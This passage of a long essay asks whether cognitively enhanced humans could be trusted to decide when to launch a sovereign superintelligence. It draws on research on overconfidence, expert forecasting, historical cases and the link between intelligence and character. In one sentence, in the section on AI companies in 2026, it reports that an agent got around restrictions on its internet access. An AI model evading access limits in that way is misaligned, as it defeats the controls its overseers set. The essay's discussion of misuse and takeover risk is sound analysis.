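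The one-point bias is an invented figure and is probably larger than the bias in these experiments. On a rough conversion, the 9-point gap that Stagnaro and colleagues found implies a bias of about 0.1, which would leave the best judge at 97 per cent. Kahan's 45-point gap implies a bias of about 0.6, which would leave that judge at 92 per cent. The best judge falls below 90 per cent once the bias exceeds about 0.7.

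However, the people in those experiments had almost nothing to gain from a particular answer. Someone deciding on a sovereign AI might own shares in the company that built it, or have promised investors a launch. Psychologists have not measured how much such interests would distort such a decision, but the effect is probably at least as large as that of a survey respondent's opinion on gun control.

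This bias could also lead people to favour waiting. A person who has built a career on warning about superintelligence would lose standing by declaring a design safe, and the staff of an agency that enforces the halt might lose their jobs if it ended.

The enhanced researchers would have a personal stake even if nobody paid them to reach a particular answer. Society would have raised or created them largely to solve alignment. After thirty years of work, rejecting their own design would mean admitting that they had so far failed at the purpose of their lives. Outsiders could judge the design, but few might be qualified if most of the people able to understand it had helped to make it.

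## Overconfidence among experts and very intelligent people

A judge with nothing to gain from a launch can still be overconfident. In the earlier worked example, the most dangerous judge was a poor one with an expert's confidence, so it matters a great deal whether intelligence protects people from overconfidence. Political experts, AI forecasters and some of the most gifted scientists of the last century have made confident judgments that others could later check, at least in part.

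### How people learn how sure to be

To measure calibration, psychologists collect many judgments from a person, group them by stated confidence, and count how many in each group were right. The usual summary score, which both *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* and *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describe, is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. A quiz contestant who feels 90 per cent sure on average and gets 70 per cent right is overconfident by 20 points. Someone who is far too sure about half the questions and far too unsure about the rest can score zero, so a score of zero doesn't always mean good calibration.

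Some of the overconfidence that psychologists find may come from the questions they choose. For example, most people are confident that New York is further north than Rome, but it is further south. Quiz writers like such questions because the usual rules of thumb fail on them. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when psychologists pick questions at random from a natural setting. This is more reassuring about everyday judgments than about the deployment decision, because people's rules of thumb about AI come from systems weaker than people, and a superintelligence could be an exception to all of them.

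Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, count weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated professionals. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. A bridge player bids to win a certain number of tricks and learns within minutes whether the bid was too high. But frequent feedback may not be enough for everyone. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* points out that excessive certainty is remarkably persistent, even though repeated errors ought to correct it.

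The people deciding about a sovereign AI would not get this kind of feedback. Suppose they believed that 98 per cent of the designs they approved were safe, when the true figure was 90 per cent. They would need 29 launches to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and the first failure might kill them.

They could practise on other questions. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1980 that people who answered hundreds of questions with feedback became much better calibrated, mostly after a single session. But the improvement carried over only modestly to other kinds of task.

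### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He followed 284 of them for almost 20 years. A typical question was whether a government would lose ground, keep its position or grow stronger at the next election (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). The Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* counts more than 82,000, probably because it counts the three probabilities in each forecast separately.

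The experts Philip Tetlock studied, most of whom had doctorates, were overconfident. Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that when they were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time. On average, their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each of the three possible outcomes the same probability, and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same. They were no more accurate in their own specialities than outside them.

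Knowledge did help up to a point. Berkeley undergraduates answering the same questions did far worse than the experts, a result that Collins stresses but most accounts leave out. Gardner and Tetlock think that further knowledge helps little beyond about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that a doctorate or even a Nobel Prize adds almost nothing.

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called the better ones foxes and the worse ones hedgehogs, after a Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite theory to everything and often called events certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, argued with themselves and were happy to say "maybe". They were better at both calibration and discrimination.

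Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock worked out how far each expert should have changed their mind after an unexpected event, given what they had said beforehand. Foxes moved 59 per cent of the way and hedgehogs 19 per cent. If experts should have lowered their confidence from 80 to 50 per cent, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 62 and a typical hedgehog to about 74. Many hedgehogs explained their failures as near misses, though almost nobody accepted that explanation when rivals' predictions failed.

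Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts to split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and among foxes it was 2.09. Imagining a sequence of events in detail made it seem more likely. People deciding about a sovereign AI will hear many vivid stories about how it might go wrong or cure every disease, and an imaginative committee may judge too many of them likely.

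The study is limited evidence about intelligence. Credentials are only a rough substitute for IQ, and Collins notes that the experts were answering a survey with no serious stakes and probably little time for each question. A committee with ten years to study one design would surely work harder, but it might also become more attached to its theory.

### Higher IQs and overconfidence

Dawson's survey of older people in England provides more direct evidence. The University of Bath reports that people with low IQs made errors more than twice as large as those of the top 2.5 per cent when predicting how long they would live, even after Dawson allowed for health and lifestyle. PsyPost's *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* reports that genetic variants linked to education also predicted accuracy, but more weakly than those linked to IQ. This suggests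 that the advantage does not come only from schooling.

In an earlier study from 2023, Dawson compared the financial expectations of more than 36,000 Britons with their actual outcomes. People with the highest cognitive ability were 22 per cent more likely to be realistic than those with the lowest, and 35 per cent less likely to be extremely optimistic.

People's opinions of their own intelligence are harder to interpret. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* mentions surveys in which 65 per cent of Americans thought they were more intelligent than average. Studies often find that less intelligent people overestimate their intelligence the most, but arithmetic alone can produce this pattern. If everyone guesses that their IQ is 110, someone with an IQ of 90 overestimates it by 20 points and someone with an IQ of 140 underestimates it by 30. The more intelligent person looks much more modest, although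 neither has any insight into their own intelligence.

Within the ordinary range of intelligence, smarter people seem somewhat less overconfident, at least about familiar matters such as money and health. But whether to start a superintelligence is much more like the political questions, on which highly educated people were right only about 70 per cent of the time when they felt 90 per cent sure.

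### Forecasts about AI

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites Tetlock's study as a reason to doubt that they can foresee progress in their field. It adds that long-run trends may be easier to predict, because progress in many technologies has been strikingly regular even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

The record since then is mostly one of underestimation. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected it to solve about 13 per cent, and it solved 50. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The same thing happened with FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that leading mathematicians expected to defeat AI. Within months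 of its release in November 2024, the best score rose from 2 to 25 per cent. By September 2026 an AI system had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran an existential-risk tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups spent months arguing in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but hardly changed each other's minds.

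Some of their short-term forecasts can now be checked. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent from the experts.

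Both groups underestimated AI progress, but this time the experts did so less. The four questions are limited evidence because they all concern the same technology, so a single misjudgment about the speed of progress would make a forecaster wrong on all of them. Across all subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did best on short-term questions did not differ systematically from the others in their views of the long-term risk.

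Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people generally expect too much change in the short term. Superforecasters had made their reputations largely on political questions, where predicting the status quo is usually right. If they brought that habit to another field, what they had learned from excellent feedback on politics was wrong there.

In the institute's 2026 surveys, the groups were much closer on timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI will outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which the institute also published in 2026, says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating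 progress.

None of this shows who was right about extinction. But it is dangerous for people checking a system's safety to underestimate what it can do, because they may approve precautions that would work only on a weaker one.

### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to make its nitrogen fuse, starting a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe soon found that Teller had overlooked how quickly the hot gas would lose energy as radiation.

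Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). The reaction can spread only if burning air produces energy faster than it radiates it away. They made assumptions that made ignition more likely, such as that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as possible. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Yet the report, which came after the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs, ended by calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

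This is about the best precedent for judging an irreversible risk by theory alone. Very able people thought of a danger nobody had seen, argued about it, found the error in the frightening version and got the right answer. But it helped greatly that they knew the relevant laws of physics and could choose assumptions that were bound to overstate the danger. Nobody has comparable equations for the goals of a superintelligence, and it is hard to say what a worst-case assumption about those goals would be.

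The bomb designers also made a serious mistake. In 1954 they expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, because they assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The bomb released the energy of 15 million tonnes, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that the physicists were right that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere but wrong about Castle Bravo, and he argues that this record wasn't reliable enough to justify risking the world.

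We can't judge how well the physicists reasoned from the fact that the atmosphere survived. Even if the chance of disaster, given what they knew, had been one in ten, the world would still have survived nine times out of ten. It is also unclear what risk they would have accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had set the limit at about three in a million, which in the earlier model would put *w* at 0.999997. Bethe denied that there had ever been any chance of disaster. And we don't know whether the project would have stopped if they had calculated a high risk while they thought Germany was building a bomb.

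### Von Neumann and preventive war

Supporters of enhancement often use John von Neumann as their yardstick for intelligence. Around 1950 he favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. His 1957 obituary in *Life* quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation is second-hand and he may have been showing off, but it fits a 1951 letter to the official Lewis Strauss, in which he wrote that the US–Soviet conflict would very probably end in total war.

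If a later nuclear war would be ten times as deadly as an immediate one, attacking now means fewer expected deaths when the chance of a later war would otherwise be above 10 per cent. In 1950 the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union only a handful, so it was reasonable to think that a later war would be much worse.

The decision therefore depends on *p*, and mathematical genius is little help in estimating how Soviet and American leaders would behave over the next forty years. Von Neumann seems to have treated war as close to inevitable, and he gave little weight to what might improve if both sides waited. President Truman, who had no university degree, rejected preventive war. Someone might reason as von Neumann did about superintelligence, and launch one now because they are sure a rival will soon launch a worse one.

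The war never happened, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. That counts against a *p* of 95 per cent but hardly against one of 20 per cent, and the world may have avoided war by luck on several occasions, such as the Cuban missile crisis. We can't use hindsight to show that von Neumann's arithmetic was wrong, or to settle whether a country may kill millions of people to prevent a war that might not happen. The second is a question about values, which the arithmetic leaves out.

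We also can't tell from one case how common such mistakes are among people of von Neumann's ability, and other brilliant people opposed preventive war. But the case does show that the kind of mind Yudkowsky and Soares hope for can be very confident about an irreversible step that most people are now glad nobody took. By 1955 von Neumann sounded more careful. In an essay on surviving new technology, he placed his hopes in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

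### Intelligent people who ignore AI risk

In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Wei Dai doubted that strategic competence depends much on intelligence, since so few of the millions of people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk. He names the mathematician Terence Tao as one who does not. Dai thinks one can no longer say that such people have never thought about the problem, as one could ten years ago, because AI is now in the news every day. He adds that even people who work on it took years to write down obvious strategic arguments.

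If he is right, enhancement would leave humanity's most serious weakness almost untouched while creating more and harder strategic problems for it.

Benson-Tilsen questioned the estimated number of people with IQs above 145. A bell curve based on scores in rich countries gives about 11 million worldwide, but he thinks the true figure is much lower. Dai's recalculations ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million. The argument works about equally well with any of these figures.

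His main reply is that strategic competence is similar to wisdom, deep empathy and skill at solving philosophical problems. He guesses that each requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence still helps people with those traits a lot, and it can make up some of the difference for people without them, but only with great effort and the right culture. He concludes that enhancement would still be valuable, as would learning how to develop the other traits, for example through better parenting.

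This view is plausible but hard to test while the traits remain unknown, because someone who holds it can conclude that any clever person who ignores AI risk lacks them and that anyone who works on it has them.

Able people might also stay away from AI safety for other reasons, such as incentives. A mathematician who leaves her field to work on it may give up income and standing, while any benefit of her work goes to everybody. She may understand the danger and still leave it to others. A leading cancer researcher may also reasonably think that the world needs her to keep researching cancer.

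Or she may think she has no power to change anything. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust that make other people cooperate, and much less from clever scheming. For example, governments would not have to listen to Tao even if he devoted himself to AI risk.

Many able people also think the risk is small. The superforecasters of 2022 were careful and well informed, and their median estimate was 0.38 per cent. But a 0.38 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means about 30 million expected deaths. If nearly all of the world's most intelligent people ignore a problem of that size, its low probability can't be the whole reason.

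If the problem is incentives or lack of power, society could partly address it by paying enhanced people to study the launch decision and giving them the authority to make it. But if Dai's explanation is correct, enhanced people would still miss the most important considerations even then.

### The AI companies in 2026

The conduct of AI company leaders provides some evidence about which explanation is best. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed controlling and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic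 released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Some companies slowed parts of their work. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models that month after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October. But no company stopped building AI altogether. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

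Some staff went further than their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported in September, but most of his colleagues stayed.

These capable people say publicly that the danger is serious, so a failure to notice it can't explain why they continue. They may be caught in a race in which any company that stops alone hands its lead to a less careful one. They may also believe, as people tend to, that they are the careful ones. A cynic would say that the warnings are good publicity or an attempt to restrict competitors. Their behaviour so far fits all of these explanations. Their response to a binding limit that applied to every company and cost them money would be more informative.

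This is discouraging for Benson-Tilsen, who expects more intelligent AI researchers to recoil once they understand what they are building. Understanding the danger has led some companies to pause for weeks and a few people to resign, but it has not ended the race. The enhancement proposal would avoid part of this problem by halting the race before the enhanced people start work, but the problem would return if several countries were ready to launch a superintelligence when the halt ended.

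### Who would notice the mistake

Unusually intelligent people have another reason to become overconfident. Benson-Tilsen suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that people with enhanced intelligence might become too impressed with their abilities because they were the cleverest people around. They might then stop listening to advice, trust their own judgment about when to break rules, and overrate their ability to handle AI. Someone can be far better than everyone else at a problem and still be nowhere near good enough to solve it.

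Colleagues ordinarily catch such mistakes. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after working on it for seven years, mostly in secret. Nick Katz, one of the few people able to check the proof, kept asking about a step he could not follow, and it turned out to contain a serious gap. Wiles needed another year and the help of a former student to fix it.

In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki released several hundred pages in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, using a theory he had largely developed himself. Very few people could follow it. In 2018 two leading German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, said they had found a gap that could not be repaired. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. Most specialists doubt the proof, but he still defends it.

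The number of peers matters because a flaw is more likely to be found when more qualified people look for it. Suppose a design contains a fatal flaw, and each qualified reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. A single reviewer would miss it 70 per cent of the time, but ten reviewers would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. Less able reviewers are a poor substitute if the flaw is subtle enough. If each had a one in a thousand chance of finding it, a thousand of them would still all miss it 37 per cent of the time.

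Wei Dai once asked Yudkowsky how his teammates would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Dai's preferred comparison is cryptography. Researchers published proofs that certain encryption methods were secure, and the whole field had every reason to look for errors in them, but some of the methods turned out years later to be insecure because the proofs relied on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. Benson-Tilsen answers that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure, and can know in what sense they are secure. Both would want an extremely thorough review before anyone launched a powerful AI, which for Dai means thousands of first-rate researchers working for years or decades.

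People must also be willing to disagree with the person they most admire. *The problem of graceful deference* describes its author's work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, around 2016. He could give an elaborate strategic justification for the work, but wishes he had told people he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on AI risk, but suspects Yudkowsky's influence led the field to invest too much in technical research. Anyone who heard several researchers give the same justification would have thought that several people had checked it.

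## Whether more intelligent people have better values

Colleagues who can find mistakes in a design may not notice that its designer wants the wrong thing. A committee could judge the safety of a sovereign AI perfectly, with exactly the right degree of confidence, and still start it in order to rule everybody else. Some supporters of enhancement hope that greater intelligence would make this less likely.

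Suppose a man dislikes cruelty and eats bacon every morning. If he were more intelligent, he might realise that eating bacon conflicts with his dislike of cruelty. He might also begin to care about pigs as much as he cares about dogs, which would change his values and not just his understanding of them. And he might give up bacon. None of these changes follows automatically from the others, and many people who think they shouldn't eat bacon still eat it.

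### Cleverness without goodness

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people more intelligent without also making them more moral would raise the risk of catastrophe. They defended the argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). It runs as follows:

1. Harming people is much easier than benefiting them to the same extent.
2. Science is putting the means of mass killing into more hands, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science.
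3. Among billions of people, a few are bound to want to use those means.
4. Nobody can yet make people moral enough to prevent this, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and enhancement makes it worse, until someone finds an effective way to improve people morally.

To support the first step, Persson and Savulescu point out that almost any driver could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, while most drivers will never have a chance to save that many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. The most extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They think nobody could do as much good, because a person who saves the world today can't guarantee that it survives tomorrow.

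A sovereign AI might be an exception, since a successful one could protect people for a very long time. That would make the possible benefit comparable to the possible harm, but it wouldn't make the benefit as easy to achieve.

Their argument relies heavily on the number of people who could do the harm. Suppose a million people could each destroy the world, and each had a one in a million chance of trying in any given year. The chance that at least one would try within a year would be 63 per cent. If only the nine governments with nuclear weapons could destroy the world, each with the same chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be less than one in 100,000.

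Benson-Tilsen starts from the same asymmetry but expects extra intelligence to help mainly with doing good. This expectation holds only for people who already have the means to do harm, and Persson and Savulescu worry about those who don't have them yet. A halt on AI would at first limit how many people had the means to do harm. But governments would presumably enforce it by watching large computing centres, and a sufficiently brilliant researcher might find a way to build a superintelligence without such a centre.

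### Better reasoning as moral improvement

The bioethicist John Harris rejects almost every step of the argument. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he denies that harming people is easier than helping them. In 2009, for example, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight with 290 people aboard, and probably saved them all within moments. Smallpox vaccination has saved far more people.

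Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument here. They reply that Schuringa could save those people only because someone was trying to kill them. Eradicating smallpox took the World Health Organization ten years of work in every country, whereas terrorists who released the virus at the major airports could start an epidemic much faster.

Harris argues more convincingly that making people kinder would not stop a well-meaning person from causing a disaster by miscalculation, but making them more intelligent might. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village would have global village idiots and that "just one could be too many". The argument is especially relevant to a sovereign AI, which an honest committee could launch by mistake.

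Another difficulty is that biological moral enhancement would require much new science. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that people might need cognitive enhancement both to produce that science and to survive problems such as climate change. Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, agree that Persson and Savulescu's proposal could delay the moral enhancement they want.

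Persson and Savulescu reply that they never meant to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They want scientists to pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, and to use some of the added intelligence to work on the latter. This makes the dispute smaller than it first looked. But they still suspect that technological progress has been bad on balance since about the middle of the twentieth century, and will remain so until people can handle its most destructive products responsibly.

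Harris's most important claim for the enhancement proposal is that moral improvement consists largely of better reasoning. He thinks racism, unlike a brute reaction such as a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs about other groups or reckless generalisations from a few cases, and that education and logic can correct both. He credits education, public disapproval and new laws with greatly reducing racism over the past century.

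Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but say that people can realise racism rests on falsehoods and still feel hostile towards outsiders. They cite Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, where hostility that many people had thought dormant turned into mass killing. They also suggest that the gap between knowing what is right and wanting to do it may explain why morality has improved so much less than technology since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates.

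Harris accepts that there is a gap between knowing what is good and doing it. He writes that ethical expertise is being better at knowing what is good, "not 'being better at being good'", and he thinks human freedom lies in that gap. So even if he is right about reasoning, enhanced people might know exactly what they ought to do with a superintelligence and do something else.

The two sides later moved slightly closer together. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu say that effective moral enhancement requires moral reasoning. According to Harris's reply, *Moral Blindness* (2016), they also now distinguish improving morality itself from making people more motivated to be moral. The distinction matters because a fanatic is already highly motivated to do what he thinks is right, and more motivation would make him more dangerous.

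### Whether reasoning can find moral truths

If there are moral truths that people can discover by thinking, then more intelligent people should discover more of them, as they do in mathematics. Their values should also become more alike, just as mathematicians who check the same proof usually agree about it.

The philosopher David Hume thought that people use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but that their wants come from their feelings. On this view, a cruel man who knows all the facts and has consistent aims has not made an error that better reasoning would correct. A commenter on the Arbital page on task AI calls the choices that reason leaves open "Humean degrees of freedom in values", and cites them as a reason to keep people involved in decisions even when a machine is far better at answering well-defined questions.

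In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. A realist can still believe that these truths are too hard for people to find, or that someone who finds them may not care about them.

Even if Hume was right, intelligence could improve values a good deal by correcting factual mistakes, as in Harris's example of racism, and exposing contradictions, as with the man who eats bacon. The two views have different implications only when people still disagree after correcting their mistakes. For instance, two perfectly informed people might disagree about how much danger the living should accept for the sake of future generations. If reasoning can settle this, the enhanced people who settled it could offer everyone else their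 argument. Otherwise, they would have no better claim to decide than anyone else.

### Intelligence and character

Psychologists can't measure how good someone's values are, but they do measure traits such as compassion and honesty. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 272 studies with more than 162,000 participants. The table shows the results for the traits most relevant to character.

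| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | 109,984 |
| Honesty–humility | 0.02 | 32,165 |
| Avoidance of greed | 0.06 | 29,846 |
| Altruism | −0.07 | 28,635 |
| Compassion | 0.10 | 3,044 |
| Openness to values | 0.16 | 32,731 |

Most of these correlations are close to zero. The correlation for compassion comes from a fairly small group, and a different questionnaire gave 0.01. Anglim and colleagues also found little sign of curved relationships, so character doesn't appear to suddenly improve or deteriorate among the most intelligent participants.

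Openness to values has the strongest correlation with intelligence, and it mostly reflects liberal and unconventional views. This suggests that intelligence is related to what people value, but conservatives and liberals would disagree about whether more intelligent people's values are better.

These results come from questionnaires in which people describe themselves, and callous people may not admit to being callous. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Dark Triad–intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) looked at the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a tendency to manipulate others coldly for one's own ends. It found no consistent relationship between any of the three and intelligence across 48 groups of participants. It concluded that the evidence supports neither the idea of the evil genius nor the idea that less intelligent people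 compensate by manipulating others.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) reached much the same result with 143 studies. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning, reports that the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 in the earlier analysis and from −0.06 to 0.08 in the later one. Its own results were closer to some of the larger effects in those analyses, and it could not explain why. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* (2024) also mentions a meta-analysis that linked Machiavellianism to higher fluid intelligence.

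Even a small correlation could matter if one bad person is enough to do serious harm. About 2.3 per cent of people score more than two standard deviations above average on a given trait, or roughly 5 people in a project of 200. If the trait were Machiavellianism and its correlation with intelligence were 0.08, a gain of 45 IQ points for everyone in the project would raise the expected number to about 8. If the correlation were −0.06, the number would fall to about 3. Enhancement alone would not remove such people from the project in either case. As with wisdom, these estimates assume that intelligence itself causes the difference.

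### What people do

Questionnaires may not show how people behave when acting morally requires a sacrifice. In 2019 the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos reported experiments in which people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by cheating the other, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. The more and less intelligent groups at first cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose almost to its maximum in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others.

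This is good evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate, but it doesn't show that it makes them kinder. The effect was strong when players had to weigh a quick gain against a later loss, so the more intelligent players may just have been better at seeing that cheating would leave them worse off in the end. Someone in command of a superintelligence might never need anybody's cooperation again, and so might lose that reason to be fair.

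Another way to test this is to study professional ethicists, who are intelligent and think about right and wrong for a living. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 of them in 2014, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about matters including voting, charity, blood donation and calling one's mother, and checked some of the answers against records of what people had done. The ethicists did not behave unequivocally better than the other groups on any issue.

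Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the other professors, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, but this time they ate less meat. Reflection can affect students' behaviour too. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer found in 2020 that the share of students' larger food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent after a class on the ethics of eating meat, but stayed the same among students who had discussed charity instead.

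All the professors were highly educated, so these studies are better evidence about moral reflection than about IQ. They also concern small duties, such as not eating meat. Few ordinary temptations resemble the chance to use a superintelligence to gain power over millions of people.

Evidence about people in power is much thinner and less comforting. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to 21 leading Nazis before and during their trial at Nuremberg. They averaged 128, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Leaders of any government might score well, so this doesn't show that intelligence made them worse, but it didn't keep them from helping to lead the Nazi regime.

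In experiments that Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published in 2015, leaders chose how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options took more at their followers' expense. People who had scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but power affected them too.

### The claim that humans come "pre-aligned"

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems don't, because the most intelligent humans share the basic social motives of everyone else. Their comparison of augmented humans with AI systems is reasonable. Augmented humans would have ordinary human brains and emotions, so other people could understand them fairly easily. They would also need only enough intelligence to design a safe superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to keep their minds intact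 while becoming vastly superhuman.

The personality data support the claim that very intelligent people have much the same motives as everybody else, but those motives include ambition, resentment and loyalty to one's own group. An ordinary human brain does not guarantee good values, since Göring had one too. A person can love their children, help their neighbours and still want a superintelligence to serve only their own country.

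Yudkowsky and Soares rely only partly on ordinary motives. They expect the remaining problems to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

Choosing altruistic people would help, but the selection would have to be very accurate. Suppose that one candidate in 100 would abuse great power, and that a test rejects 80 per cent of these abusers and passes 90 per cent of everyone else. Without the test, a group of 100 people would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one abuser. If all 100 had passed the test, the chance would be 20 per cent. The real figure might be higher, because someone who wanted power would have reason to appear altruistic during the selection.

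Starting with altruistic people is also impossible with Benson-Tilsen's preferred method, in which parents would have children with many gene variants linked to high IQ. Nobody can observe an embryo's character. People could observe the children for twenty years before trusting them with anything important, but by then the children would be much more intelligent than the people assessing them.

If enhancement were slow, other people could notice a bad change and stop the process. But if assessors compared each stage only with the one before, they might miss a large change that built up in small steps. If a person's priorities after each step correlated at 0.95 with their priorities before it, and the changes were independent, the correlation with their original priorities would fall to 0.60 after ten steps. Assessors would need to compare enhanced people with their original selves, and it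 would help if some assessors remained unenhanced.

A good institution could make up for bad individuals by preventing any one person from starting a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say little about how to design such an institution, though they acknowledge that incentives and conflicts between the group and those it serves would matter far more there than in other organisations.

### The temptation to misuse a task AI

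Those institutions would have to last longest if people used a task AI during the wait, because every order they gave it would be another chance to misuse it.

If there were a 0.5 per cent chance each year that whoever controlled a task AI would use it to seize power, the chance of this happening within 40 years would be 18 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be 55 per cent. The value of waiting, *w*, would fall accordingly, and people might reasonably launch a sovereign that they would otherwise have studied for longer. This drawback of the task AI route counts against the technical reasons for thinking such a system safer.

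The temptation to take control might also be strongest for altruistic people. A selfish commander might want personal luxury, but one who cared deeply about strangers could see millions dying of diseases that superintelligence could cure, and rival governments standing in the way. They could give a series of orders, each for an excellent reason, until nobody was able to refuse the next one. A more intelligent commander would be better at foreseeing this outcome, but also better at finding reasons to justify each order.

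### Enhancement that changes people's values

Enhancement might also change what people care about. If the man who ate bacon came to care about pigs after thinking carefully, he would probably be glad of the change, and his earlier self might have accepted it. Value drift is a change the person would not have endorsed beforehand, such as losing interest in his children after an operation.

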